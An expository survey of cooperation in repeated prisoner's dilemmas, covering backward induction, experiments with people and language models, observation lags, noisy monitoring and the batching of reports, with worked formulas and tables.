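Flood and Dresher's colleagues knew in 1950 that they would play a hundred rounds, and they still cooperated often. Later experiments tested whether people learn to defect after playing several such games. *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2018) combines data from earlier experiments and a new one. How often people cooperated at the start depended on the payoffs and the number of rounds, neither of which should matter under backward induction. Much of this variation followed the strategic risk of cooperating, as it does in games without a known end.

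With experience, people came to use threshold strategies, in which they cooperated as long as their partner did, up to a chosen round, and then defected. Among pairs that had established cooperation, the first defection came earlier as they played more games. Backward induction predicts this direction, but the change was slow. One possible reason is that, under the standard payoffs, a player does best by defecting one round before its partner. If the partner will first defect in round 10, defecting in round 9 yields 9 over the last three rounds, while defecting in round 8 yields 7. Neither player therefore has reason to jump straight to defection in round 1.

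Some people cooperate even in the last round. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) puts the usual share at 10% to 20%.

### Language models: announced and open endings

An experiment can test backward induction only if the players know when the game ends. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), language models that could exchange messages cooperated in 89% to 95% of moves through all 15 rounds. The first version of the paper counted this as a departure from backward induction. A correction points out that nobody had told the models how many rounds there would be.

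Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, compared games with announced and random endings. They gave six models the instructions from Pedro Dal Bó's 2005 experiment with people, and matched each announced length to a continuation probability that gave the same expected number of rounds. The table gives the percentage of cooperative moves.

| Rounds (announced or expected) | People, announced | People, random | Models, announced | Models, random |
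|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9 | 16 | 33 |
| 2 | 10 | 27 | 21 | 38 |
| 4 | 21 | 38 | 24 | 38 |

The models' averages resemble the human pattern in the bottom two rows, but the top row shows that the models reacted to the mention of a possible future even when its probability was zero. A game with a continuation probability of zero is the same as a single announced round, yet the models cooperated twice as often when the instructions described it as a probability. Claude 3.5's cooperation rate rose from 38% to 100%.

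Results also varied widely between models. With four rounds, Claude 3.5 cooperated 31% of the time under an announced ending and 99% under a random one, and Claude 3.7 went from 41% to 66%. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 cooperated less under the random ending. o1 and DeepSeek-R1 cooperated less than 5% of the time under both endings. Like Claude 3.7 in this experiment, they are reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. With these payoffs, the patience threshold is about 0.54 and δ* about 0.67. Both are below the random ending's continuation probability of 0.75, so cooperation was an equilibrium under that ending. The known ending therefore can't be the main reason o1 and DeepSeek-R1 defected.

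Other reasoning models did cooperate less when the game had a known last round. In Zhu and colleagues' game with changing partners, these models mostly defected if the last round was known, even when agents could publicly report how others had behaved. With the same public reports but no last round, the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.1 always cooperated, and o4-mini did so 98% of the time. Some chat models, which answer without long reasoning, cooperated at high rates even with a known last round.

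### Do models unravel from the end?

Affonso provides the broadest round-by-round evidence. He tested 25 models from seven developers. Each prompt stated the current round and the total number of rounds, so the models didn't have to keep count. The table shows the percentage of cooperative moves in ten-round games, pooled over ten types of cooperation game.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 8 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
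|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 65.5 | 60.9 | 32.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 64.4 | 58.9 | 58.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 62.0 | 64.8 | 56.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 62.5 | 55.6 | 56.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 12.8 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9 | 54.1 | 54.1 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.5 | 32.1 | 30.4 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7 | 50.0 | 47.1 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.5 |

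Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-4.1 defected in round 10 but cooperated about as often in round 9 as in round 8, so they took only the first step of backward induction. Affonso compares the Gemini pattern to the reputation-building in Kreps and colleagues' model. There may be a simpler explanation. The larger models in the study, including Gemini 3 Pro, played only against fixed strategies, and the best plan against tit-for-tat or grim trigger with the standard payoffs is to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth.

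Claude Opus 4.6 treated the last round like any other. Across all rounds, it cooperated 93% of the time after the other player had cooperated and 5% after a defection, so its 57% cooperation rate in round 10 was strongly conditional on the other player's moves. Affonso suggests that the newer Claude models value cooperation for its own sake, but acknowledges that they may not apply backward induction in this game. GPT-5 Nano defected almost constantly, which is consistent with the full backward induction argument, but it could equally have been treating every round as a single game.

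Cooperation doesn't consistently unravel more in newer models. In the last round, it fell by 29 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and not at all for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Google's models moved from hardly cooperating to cooperating until the last round. OpenAI's overall cooperation rate fell from 50% in GPT-4o Mini to 6% in GPT-5 Mini, but was 48% in the larger and later GPT-5.4. These comparisons are rough, since each of the larger models played only one game per opponent and type of game. The pool of games also includes one about visiting a crowded bar, in which neither choice is always better.

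Smaller models may not even give less in the last round, which is the first step in reasoning back from the end. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) tested Qwen 2.5 models with up to 32 billion parameters in a public goods game, in which four players each choose how many of 20 tokens to put into a shared pot. The largest model gave 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the end was random than when it was fixed. But when the prompt pointed out the last round, that model still gave its usual amount at every sampling temperature but one. People's contributions in the same game fell by about 0.9 tokens a round. Teo concludes that the model had learned to associate open-ended games with cooperation and did not reason back from the end.

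Defecting in the last round can also be a mistake. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) had groups of six agents, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 4.5, pay into a pool for ten rounds. If the pool missed its target, everyone risked losing their savings. Suppose all six have paid exactly their share for nine rounds. If they all pay again in round 10, each keeps 20 units for certain. A player who withholds the last payment has 22 units left, but the group then misses the target, and even a 10% risk of losing everything cuts the expected amount to 19.8. In groups that mixed two models, a single agent that stopped paying in round 10 often caused the group to fail.

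People tend to defect earlier as they play more games with a known last round, but language models usually start each game with no memory of earlier ones. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) gave four models a form of memory. The models played several three-round dilemmas, and after each one Claude Opus 4.1 wrote strategic lessons for the next game. In a final ten-round public goods game with fines, groups with these lessons earned 27% less than groups that had played no earlier games. One agent defected in round 1 because the lessons had led it to expect mutual defection. Groups that played the same short games but received only generic advice earned more than both other sets of groups, which suggests that the written lessons, not the earlier games, reduced earnings.

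## When the other player's moves are seen late

The patience threshold of 0.5 assumes that each player sees the other's last move before choosing its next one. Often, players see moves later than that. For example, two companies' agents might act every few minutes but read each other's activity logs only once an hour, so a defection can go unanswered for many rounds. If the reports are late but accurate, we can calculate exactly how much more patience cooperation needs.

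### The threshold with a lag

The observation lag K is the number of extra rounds before a player learns what the other did. With K = 0, players see a move from round 1 before they choose in round 2, as in the basic model. With K = 4, they see it just before round 6.

Suppose both players use grim trigger and one of them starts to defect. The other keeps cooperating until the first defection comes to light, so the defector gets T for K + 1 rounds and P in every round after that. This is worth (1 − δᴷ⁺¹)T + δᴷ⁺¹P per round, while cooperation is worth R. Cooperation is at least as good if

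δᴷ⁺¹ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the standard payoffs, the condition is now δᴷ⁺¹ ≥ 0.5 instead of δ ≥ 0.5. If δ is a continuation probability, this means the game must have at least a 50% chance of still running when the punishment starts. No other strategy can sustain cooperation in every round with a lower δ, because no player can respond to a defection before learning of it.

A lag also makes cooperation riskier. A grim-trigger player who meets a permanent defector gets S for K + 1 rounds instead of one. The strategic-risk threshold changes in the same way as the patience threshold, so δᴷ⁺¹ must be at least 0.6 for cooperation to be the less risky choice. The table gives both thresholds for the standard payoffs, and the expected number of rounds if δ is a continuation probability.

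| Lag K | Patience threshold | Expected rounds | Strategic-risk threshold δ* | Expected rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.6 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 0.707 | 3.4 | 0.775 | 4.4 |
| 4 | 0.871 | 7.7 | 0.903 | 10.3 |
| 9 | 0.933 | 14.9 | 0.950 | 20.1 |

Each extra round of lag increases the expected game length needed for cooperation by about 1.4 rounds, or about two rounds using δ*. A game with a continuation probability of 0.9 lasts ten rounds on average, so it can sustain cooperation with a lag of up to five rounds. However, cooperating is the riskier choice when the lag is more than three rounds.

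These figures apply only if players also learn their own payoffs late. A player who cooperates and immediately receives 0 knows that the other defected, regardless of the official report. *Delayed Perfect Monitoring in Repeated Games* (Kinateder, 2010) avoids this problem by assuming that players learn their payoffs only after the longest delay in the group.

An agent that sees everything immediately but acts late gives a defector the same opportunity. If every decision takes K rounds to take effect, the victim sees a defection in the round it happens, but its reply arrives K + 1 rounds later. Sintes, Bušić and Zhu (2026), in *Structural Equivalence and Learning Dynamics in Delayed Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, prove a general version of this equivalence for teams whose members share one reward. Under either delay, an agent has the same information when choosing the move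 that takes effect in a given round: what it had observed up to K rounds earlier and its own moves since then. The same plans are therefore available in both cases, provided the agents also start with the same information. In the paper's experiments, however, agents found it harder to learn when they acted late than when they saw late, partly because standard algorithms credited rewards to the wrong actions.

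For machines, it helps to measure the lag in seconds. Suppose two agents act once a second, each sees the other's moves ten seconds late, and their relationship has a 1% chance of ending each second. A defector faces punishment after eleven seconds, and the relationship has about a 90% chance of lasting that long, far above the 50% that cooperation needs. If the agents act ten times a second instead, K rises from 10 to 100, but δ is closer to 1, so the chance is still about 90%. A lag of a few seconds therefore threatens cooperation only if the relationship could easily end within seconds. This reasoning assumes that reports are accurate, and when they are noisy, waiting for them can even help cooperation.

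### Waiting before responding

Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers (2011), in *Delayed-Response Strategies in Repeated Games with Observation Lags*, found a way to carry over almost any equilibrium from a game without a lag to the same game with one. Their method applies to strategies other than grim trigger and games other than the prisoner's dilemma. The players split the game into K + 1 interleaved games, or threads, and keep the threads strictly separate.

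With a lag of two, for example, there are three threads. The first consists of rounds 1, 4, 7, …, the second of rounds 2, 5, 8, …, and the third of rounds 3, 6, 9, …. In round 4 the players respond only to what happened in round 1, which both have seen by then. They ignore rounds 2 and 3, even if they have already learned something about them. Within a thread, the players know the whole history before they move, so each thread is an ordinary repeated game without a lag. Successive moves in a thread are K + 1 rounds apart, so its discount factor is δᴷ⁺¹.

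If an arrangement is an equilibrium without a lag whenever δ is above 0.8, it is an equilibrium with a lag of four whenever δ⁵ is above 0.8, which means δ must be above about 0.956. This works for any stage game and any number of players. It also works if the lag varies at random but never exceeds K, because the players can wait for the longest possible lag. Sufficiently patient players can therefore still sustain every payoff under a limited lag that they could sustain without one.

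Tit-for-tat already works this way. A player who copies the latest move it has seen is copying the move from K + 1 rounds ago, which belongs to the same thread. This limits the damage when someone defects by accident. Without a lag, two tit-for-tat players take turns defecting in every round after the mistake and average 2.5 each. With a lag of four, they retaliate only once every five rounds and keep cooperating in the other four threads, so they average 2.9 each until the next mistake. A lag therefore makes deliberate defection more tempting but makes retaliation after a single defection less frequent.

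### Reports that are random, lost or undated

Lags cause more trouble if they have no upper limit and each player knows only when its own reports arrive. A player who has defected can't tell whether the other player knows about the defection yet. Some reports will also arrive after the next round of their thread, however far apart the threads are.

Fudenberg and colleagues use enough threads to make such reports rare. Suppose that half of all reports arrive immediately, half of the rest one round later, and so on. With seven threads, more than 99% of reports arrive in time. The players also need strategies that still work when an occasional report is late. For two players, the construction divides each thread into blocks. At the start of a block, a player's best plan doesn't depend on what the other player has seen, so a report that arrives after its block has ended gives neither player a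 reason to behave differently. With these strategies, the folk theorem holds for two patient players if reports are nearly always accurate when they arrive and few of them go missing.

Missing reports do little damage to simple cooperation. If each report has a chance e of never arriving, and the others arrive without delay, the patience threshold of grim trigger with the standard payoffs is 1/(2 − e) for small e. Losing one report in ten raises the threshold from 0.5 to only 0.53, because a permanent defector who escapes notice in one round will probably be noticed in the next. The damage is serious when one player hardly ever sees the other's moves, because the other then has little reason not to defect.

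Groups that receive noisy evidence need to share it. In Fudenberg and colleagues' model, all players eventually get the same evidence about a round, but at different times. Each player announces what it has received or that it has received nothing. If the announcements conflict, or if nobody has received anything, the players stop cooperating in that thread. An agent that has seen nothing might therefore invent a report to keep cooperation going. It has no reason to lie if another player has probably seen the real evidence and would contradict the invented report.

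This makes a shared failure worse than separate ones. Suppose an outage that blinds every agent is as likely as a fault that blinds only one. An agent that sees nothing must then put the chance that nobody saw anything at roughly one half, even if both kinds of failure are very rare. The proof doesn't cover this case, but it does allow the announcements themselves to be late, as long as the delay is bounded, because the players can announce in one round of a thread and respond in the next.

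All of this requires timestamps that show which round each report refers to. Without them, players couldn't sort the reports into threads. If the players have agreed to cooperate in every round, an undated report of a defection still proves a breach. But if they take turns exploiting each other, the same report could describe either a breach or a scheduled turn. In software, a server can easily attach a timestamp to every move.

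Fudenberg and colleagues leave open whether the two-player result extends to larger groups that can't exchange messages, and how quickly lags could lengthen as players become more patient.

### Slow links in a group

In a group, some members may learn of a defection well before others. Kinateder's example has three players who see each other's moves with different delays. Each gets 3 if all cooperate and 1 if all defect. A lone defector gets 4, two defectors get 2 each, and anyone who cooperates while another player defects gets 0.

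If everyone sees everything at once, a defector gets 4 and then 1 in every later round. It gains 1 now and loses 2 in each round after that, so cooperation needs a δ of at least 1/3. Now suppose that players 1 and 3 see each other's moves one round late, while player 2 sees both immediately and both see player 2 immediately. If player 1 defects, player 2 retaliates in the next round but player 3 still cooperates. Player 1 therefore gets 4, then 2, then 1 forever. It has no reason to defect if

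2δ + δ² ≥ 1,

which means a δ of at least 0.414. A single slow link raises the threshold for the whole arrangement, because players 1 and 3 now need more patience than player 2.

The damage is limited, however, because one observer who reacts at once cuts the defector's payoff from 4 to 2, which is less than the 3 from cooperation. If all the links were slow, the defector would keep getting 4. With a lag of K on only one link, the condition becomes 2δ + δᴷ⁺¹ ≥ 1, and the threshold never exceeds 1/2 for any K. With a lag of four rounds, the threshold is about 0.49 if only one link is slow and about 0.80 if all of them are. A designer who can't speed up every connection could get most of the benefit by making sure that at least one other agent sees each agent's moves immediately.

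It also matters here that punishing doesn't lower the punisher's own payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who learns of a defection can start defecting at once, because defection is its best move anyway. For games where punishing does lower the punisher's payoff, Kinateder's general strategy has the players carry on as planned until all of them have learned of the deviation, and then punish together. This is enough for a folk theorem in which each pair of players has a different fixed delay.

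In *Cooperation Under Network-Constrained Communication*, Mordo, Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025) consider two software vendors that each run a security program on the same servers. At each server, the two programs play a prisoner's dilemma once, in which they decide whether to share threat data. The servers take turns in a random order. If one program defects, the other sends an alarm through the network, and every program the alarm reaches defects from then on.

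Cooperation doesn't unravel from the end, even though the number of rounds is fixed, because a program can't tell how many servers have already had their turn, or whether its own is the last. If it could count them, it would defect at the last one. With the standard payoffs, Mordo and colleagues' condition guarantees that cooperation is an equilibrium with three or more servers if alarms arrive instantly. The minimum rises to seven servers if an alarm can take one round to cross the network, 17 if it can take four, and 34 if it can take nine. In a very large network, the condition holds as long as the slowest alarm takes fewer rounds than about 29% of the number of servers.

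According to *Games with Delays. A Frankenstein Approach* (2015), threads also work in games on graphs, where each move can change the game's state, but the threads need more careful scheduling because the state may have changed by the time a report arrives.

### People who can react within a second

Friedman and Oprea (2012), in *A Continuous Dilemma*, tested what happens when people can respond almost immediately. Pairs of students played a prisoner's dilemma for 60 seconds, and each could switch between cooperating and defecting at any time. They saw the other's current move, both players' payoffs so far and the time remaining. Each student played 32 games, with a new partner each time. In other sessions, the researchers divided the 60 seconds into eight subperiods, and people saw the other's choice only at the end of each subperiod. In a third type of session, people made a single choice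 for the whole minute.

After the first twelve games, the median rate of mutual cooperation was 89% in continuous time, 25% with eight subperiods and zero with a single choice. The averages were nearly 80%, about 30% and zero. All three games had a known end, so backward induction predicts defection throughout.

People in continuous time typically took about three seconds to reach mutual cooperation from a random start. In almost half of the cases, the pair then cooperated until the end. When somebody defected, there were usually less than three seconds left. The median response to a defection took 0.62 seconds, so defecting earlier gained very little. A few people tried switching to defection and back before the other could react, which earned a fraction of a cent each time. Most early defections ended quickly, and in 82% of cases the defector was the first to return to cooperation.

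Friedman and Oprea explain this by assuming that people don't mind losing a very small amount. Suppose that a player simply cooperates until the other defects, and let τ be the reaction time as a share of the whole game. When S is 0, this plan earns at most (T + P − R)τ less than the best possible reply, whenever the other decides to defect. With T = 18, R = 10 and P = 4, the largest possible loss is about 1% of the payoff from full cooperation if people react within 0.6 seconds. With eight subperiods it is 15%, which is much harder to ignore. With some further assumptions about when people stop cooperating, the model predicts a median cooperation rate of

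1 − √2 × τ × T/(R − P).

The table compares this prediction with the median rates of mutual cooperation, in percent. R was always 10 and S was always 0.

| Payoffs | Continuous, predicted | Continuous, observed | Eight subperiods, predicted | Eight subperiods, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 14, P = 4 | 96.7 | 93.1 | 58.8 | 75.0 |
| T = 18, P = 4 | 95.8 | 89.0 | 47.0 | 50.0 |
| T = 14, P = 8 | 90.1 | 90.5 | 0 | 0 |
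| T = 18, P = 8 | 87.3 | 81.1 | 0 | 0 |

Friedman and Oprea built the model after seeing these results, so the close match is weak evidence by itself. They then ran new sessions with 2 to 60 subperiods. Cooperation never took hold with two or four subperiods, rose steadily as the subperiods became shorter, and came close to the continuous level when each lasted one second. These results also followed the formula closely. The subperiods limited both how soon people saw a move and how soon they could answer it, so the experiment can't separate their effects. In theory, cooperation depends on the total time before a reply takes effect.

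### Language models that answer late

Language models may not respond to delay as people do. Nishimoto and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 a similar 60-second dilemma with the standard payoffs and a decision every second. A defection and the reply to it took equally long to reach the server, so a ten-second delay let a defector exploit a cooperator for at least ten seconds.

The researchers tested delays of 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20 seconds, with ten trials each, and scored only the last 20 seconds of each trial. Both agents in a trial had the same delay and the same personality, described in the prompt as highly agreeable, highly neurotic and not at all conscientious. The researchers prompted the agents to maximize their own reward but didn't suggest taking advantage of the delay.

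In both models, mutual cooperation fell and then partly recovered as the delay grew, while mutual defection hardly changed. At delays of 5 and 10 seconds, the agents spent more time in states where one exploited the other, but this time fell again at 15 and 20 seconds.

Nishimoto and colleagues attribute the fall in cooperation to the incentive to defect before the other player can retaliate. In one trial with a five-second delay, an agent noted that its opponent "didn't retaliate against my defection", took this as a sign of patience, and defected again. They attribute the recovery to the agents mostly playing something like tit-for-tat and often returning to cooperation soon after defecting. A short delay then produces a rapid exchange of defections, while a long one spreads the same exchange over more time, as happens in a game with threads.

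A simple model in the same paper reproduces the pattern. With probability p, an agent copies the move it last saw from the other player. Otherwise, it defects with a probability of α times the delay in seconds. The simulations used p = 0.8 or 0.9 and α = 0.1 or 0.2, with 500 trials for each point.

The model suggests another reason cooperation recovered at long delays: the trials were too short for defection to spread. Suppose both agents start by cooperating and draw a new move every second, with p = 0.9 and α = 0.1. Mutual cooperation in the last 20 seconds is then about 47% with a delay of 5 seconds, 39% with 10, 56% with 15 and 66% with 20, which is the same fall and recovery. But if the trial went on indefinitely, the rate would drop to 25% with a delay of 5 seconds and to zero with a delay of 10 seconds or more. With a 20-second delay, the agents' decisions can't affect the server until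 second 20, and the replies arrive only at second 40, just as the scoring begins.

Real language models may not behave like this model, but their trials followed the same timetable. The researchers scored the end of each trial to give play time to settle, but a 20-second delay left little time for that. Friedman and Oprea's formula, which fits people well, predicts that with these payoffs mutual cooperation falls from 71% at 5 seconds to 41% at 10, 12% at 15 and zero at 20, with no recovery. A better test would make the trials longer in proportion to the delay, so that agents have the same number of chances to reply in every condition.

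The fall in cooperation is more believable than the recovery, since both theory and the experiments with people predict it. Even so, ten trials per delay with two models from 2025 are weak evidence. The trials also used only one personality, and the proposed explanation depends on it. Less agreeable agents might not return to cooperation so readily, and their feuds might not fade at long delays. No one seems to have repeated the experiment yet with other personalities or newer models.

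Delays of this length occur in practice, even with no network lag, because models take time to generate a response. *LOLPlay* (2026), a test of agents in the video game League of Legends, found that GPT-6 Astra took 7.5 seconds per request and completed 25% of its tasks at low reasoning effort, compared with 16.7 seconds and 17% at high effort. In a dilemma, an agent that reasons for longer would also give its partner more time to exploit it.

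Slower models don't always do worse against others, however. In *Four Bridges* (2026), a game about deception in which models act whenever they are ready, GPT-5.6 Terra was the fastest, with a median response time of 2.4 seconds, and typically got 13 turns in a game. Grok 4.6 was the slowest, at 8.7 seconds, and typically got 4. Yet speed was only weakly linked to results, and the direction of the link varied.

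Delay can also disrupt agents that have no reason to exploit each other. *ROAR* (2026) tested models in multiplayer shooting games and found that all of them scored lower on average when the game didn't wait for their decisions. Tasks that required teamwork were particularly sensitive to this delay. Some of the mismatched moves that Nishimoto and colleagues counted as exploitation may have come from agents that were trying to return to cooperation, but not at the same time.

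A related experiment varied when agents could see each other's moves, without delaying any individual report. Ilami and Heydari (2026), in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, had ten copies of a small Qwen 2.5 model play 20 rounds of six games. In some runs the agents saw more of each other's past moves early in the game, and in others late. The timing had no statistically significant effect after correction for multiple comparisons. The amount of information did matter, but in the public goods game more information reduced cooperation. Groups in that game earned most when agents saw only a summary of the last round and no individual moves. Ilami and Heydari suggest that agents tended to copy the free-riding they saw, whereas players in repeated-game theory use the same information to punish it.

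## Noisy evidence, and why less frequent reports can help

After an observation lag, a player learns exactly what the other did, but often players never find out for certain. Suppose two companies' agents run a joint data-processing job every night, and each can skip some of its checks to save computing time. Neither sees what the other did, only whether the job failed, and jobs sometimes fail even when both agents do all their checks. Game theorists call this imperfect monitoring, where players see a sign that is more likely after a defection but also occurs without one. If all players see the same sign, the monitoring is public.

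### Price wars that nobody caused

*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models a cartel whose members choose their output in secret and see only the market price. A low price can result from a member producing too much or from weak demand. Whenever the price falls below an agreed trigger, all the firms switch to their competitive output (the equilibrium of the stage game) for a fixed number of periods, then go back to restricting output.

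A firm that overproduces earns more now but makes a price war more likely. In equilibrium these effects balance, so no firm overproduces. Price wars still break out, because weak demand sometimes lowers the price. The firms know that nobody cheated, but each raises its output because that is the best reply when the others raise theirs. If the firms did not respond to low prices, overproduction would carry no risk and the cartel would collapse.

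In one of Green and Porter's examples, the price has a 2.5% chance of falling below the trigger in any week of collusion, and a price war lasts ten weeks. The firms therefore have about one price war a year and spend a fifth of their time punishing each other, even though no one has cheated. These figures are close to Porter's estimates for an American rail freight cartel in the 1880s. In this model, such price wars sustain the cartel, though many economists had taken them as a sign that it was falling apart.

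Some of this waste happens because the firms can't single anyone out. They sell the same product at the same price, so a low price doesn't implicate any particular firm, and a price war hurts them all. If the evidence shows who probably defected, players can instead shift payoffs from the suspect to the others. Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin used this idea in 1994 to prove a folk theorem for noisy public evidence. The theorem holds when the evidence distinguishes well enough between the players' possible defections.

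### Tit-for-tat with noise

Tit-for-tat is fragile because it retaliates in full against every apparent defection. *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment* (Molander, 1985) showed that even the smallest noise level drastically reduces its performance. When mistakes are rarer, two tit-for-tat players start fewer feuds, but each feud lasts longer because only another mistake can end it, so their long-run average doesn't rise above 2.25.

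Molander's remedy is to forgive some defections at random. With the standard payoffs, a player who defects once and then cooperates gains 2 in the first round and loses 3 in the second if the other player retaliates. If the other player forgives with probability q, the expected loss is 3(1 − q), so very patient players can forgive up to one defection in three without making defection profitable. When both players forgive at that rate, a single mistake leads to two retaliations on average before they return to cooperating.

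Tit-for-two-tats retaliates only after two defections in a row, so it ignores a single mistake. But an opponent can defect every other round against it and average 4 points per round, more than the 3 from steady cooperation. *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* (2016) describes random forgiveness as a way to avoid choosing between generosity and safety.

*How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wu and Axelrod, 1995) lists win-stay lose-shift and contrition as alternatives to generosity. A contrite player who defects by mistake accepts the other player's retaliation without retaliating in turn. This requires the player to know about its own mistake. If the other player misreads a cooperative move as a defection, neither of them knows that anything went wrong, and a feud starts anyway.

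People adapt to noise without being told how. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber had 384 people play prisoner's dilemmas with a continuation probability of 7/8, in which the computer sometimes reversed a player's move. Players saw the move that resulted but not the one their partner had intended. When errors were possible and cooperation was an equilibrium, people cooperated in 63% to 77% of the rounds right after their partner's first defection, compared with 13% to 42% in similar games without errors. Relatively few people used tit-for-tat or win-stay lose-shift. Players using the most common cooperative strategies responded only after two or three defections.

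With the payoffs most favourable to cooperation, people cooperated 78% of the time without errors, 82% when one move in 16 went wrong, and 59% when one in eight did. So patience with a partner's apparent defections made up for the lower error rate but not the higher one.

### What it costs to deter defection

Pearce and colleagues calculated how much of the benefit of cooperation is lost to noise. In their partnership game, each player earns 0 per round if both defect, π if both cooperate, and π + g for defecting while the other cooperates. The joint task fails with probability λ if both cooperate and with a higher probability μ if one defects. Both players see whether it failed.

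Suppose the players cooperate until a failure. A random draw that both can see then decides whether they defect forever, with probability α, or carry on as before. Write v for the average payoff per round from this arrangement. It satisfies

v = (1 − δ)π + δ(1 − αλ)v,

because the players get π now and keep the arrangement unless an innocent failure sets off the punishment. A single defection gains g now and raises the chance of failure by μ − λ, so it doesn't pay if

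(1 − δ)g ≤ δα(μ − λ)v.

The players want the smallest α that satisfies this condition, since any larger one only adds wrongful punishments. With both sides equal, the two equations give

v = π − g/(μ/λ − 1).

The payoff lost to noise depends on the ratio μ/λ, which measures how strongly a failure indicates a defection. If failures are twice as likely after a defection, the loss is g. If they are five times as likely, it is g/4. The discount factor drops out of the formula because more patient players can punish less often but lose more from each permanent punishment, and the two effects cancel.

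With π = 1, g = 0.5, λ = 0.1 and μ = 0.2, the best symmetric payoff is 0.5, so half the value of cooperation is lost to punishing failures that occur even when everyone cooperates. The arrangement needs a δ of at least about 0.91, because below that even certain punishment after every failure is too weak to deter defection.

### Releasing the results in batches

Now suppose the players still choose a move every round but see the results only every m rounds, all together. They punish with probability α if every round in the batch failed, and otherwise start afresh. The best payoff from this rule is

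v = π − [(1 − δ)/(1 − δᵐ)] × g/(μ/λ − 1).

As δ approaches 1, the fraction in square brackets approaches 1/m. With batches of four, very patient players therefore lose a quarter as much to noise.

Less frequent reports reduce the expected loss from wrongful punishment because one punishment can deter defection in all m rounds. With the numbers above, four cooperative rounds all fail by bad luck in 1 of 10,000 batches. One defection raises the chance to 2 in 10,000, two to 4, three to 8 and four to 16. Each further defection gains the same 0.5 but adds more risk than the one before it, so a punishment just likely enough to deter the first defection is more than enough to deter the others. If the results came out every round, each of the four rounds would need its own deterrent, and the players would incur the expected loss from wrongful punishment four times.

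The table shows the best payoff for very patient players, the lowest δ at which the arrangement works, and the number of rounds this δ implies if it is the probability that the game continues after each round.

| Batch size m | Best payoff | All rounds fail by bad luck | Minimum δ | Expected rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 in 10 | 0.91 | 11 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1 in 100 | 0.985 | 69 |
| 3 | 0.833 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.998 | 600 |
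| 4 | 0.875 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.9998 | 5,700 |

Less frequent reports raise the payoff, but the patience required grows very fast. A single defection in a batch of four adds only one chance in 10,000 of punishment, so the threat deters only players who care a great deal about the distant future. A looser rule, under which players punish when at least three of the four rounds fail, is more practical. It yields a payoff of about 0.83 and requires a δ of about 0.996, or some 230 expected rounds.

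For some payoffs, players can cooperate only if results are reported in batches. If g is 1.5 instead of 0.5, the formula gives −0.5 for m = 1. That is worse than the 0 from mutual defection, so no symmetric arrangement based on the public results can sustain cooperation, however patient the players are. With batches of two, the best payoff is 0.25, and with batches of four it is 0.625. The standard payoffs are the borderline case. When they are scaled so that mutual cooperation yields 1 and mutual defection 0, g is 1 and the formula gives 0 for m = 1.

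Players who get a report every round can't just agree to ignore it until the batch is complete. If round 1 succeeds, they know that the batch can no longer fail completely, so both can defect in rounds 2, 3 and 4 without any risk. Batching works only while a player doesn't know whether the batch already contains a success. Each player's own payoffs must therefore also arrive late, so that the player can't work out the results from them.

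### Faster play and greater patience

Batching reports doesn't help when the evidence is accurate. If a failure proves that someone defected, cooperating players are never punished and already get π. Reporting every m rounds then only gives a defector more time to defect before being detected. With π = 1 and g = 0.5, the condition for cooperation becomes δᵐ ≥ 1/3, so going from reports every round to every four rounds raises the minimum δ from 0.33 to 0.76 with no benefit, much as a reporting lag would.

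When evidence is accurate, playing faster has the same effect as being more patient, because both reduce how much an agent discounts future punishment. The two no longer have the same effect when evidence is noisy, because a shorter round also contains less evidence.

Suppose two agents search for software bugs together. They have a 90% chance of finding at least one in any hour if both work properly, and an 80% chance if one slacks off. An hour without a find counts as a failure, so λ is 0.1 and μ is 0.2 as before, and the best payoff is 0.5. Now let the agents choose their effort and see the results every half hour, with finds arriving at the same steady rates. The chance of finding nothing in a round is about 32% if both work and 45% if one slacks. This lowers μ/λ from 2 to 1.41, and the formula gives −0.21. Acting twice as fast has made cooperation unsustainable, even though δ per round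 is higher.

Shorter intervals do less harm when the informative events are bad ones, such as crashes. If crashes occur in 10% of hours under cooperation and 20% after a defection, they occur in about 5% and 11% of half-hours, so a crash is still about twice as likely after a defection. Patient players would still do better to count crashes over many hours, because several crashes in a row are much stronger evidence than one.

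Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, derive a general limit on how strong the incentives to cooperate can be. The limit depends on discounting, the precision of monitoring and how much payoffs vary in equilibrium, so patience can't be judged separately from the quality of evidence. In *Repeated Games with Many Players* (2026), they extend this to large groups in which noise affects each player independently. Cooperation is impossible in such groups if the information that monitoring can carry per player is much smaller than the discount rate.

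*Frequency of Interaction, Communication and Collusion* (Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo, 2019) tested part of this theory on pairs of students, who acted as firms and saw only a noisy price. Depending on the session, they could change their output every one, two or three periods. In theory, collusion was an equilibrium only with the two-period interval. With one period, players had to react to too little evidence, and with three, a defector could profit for too long.

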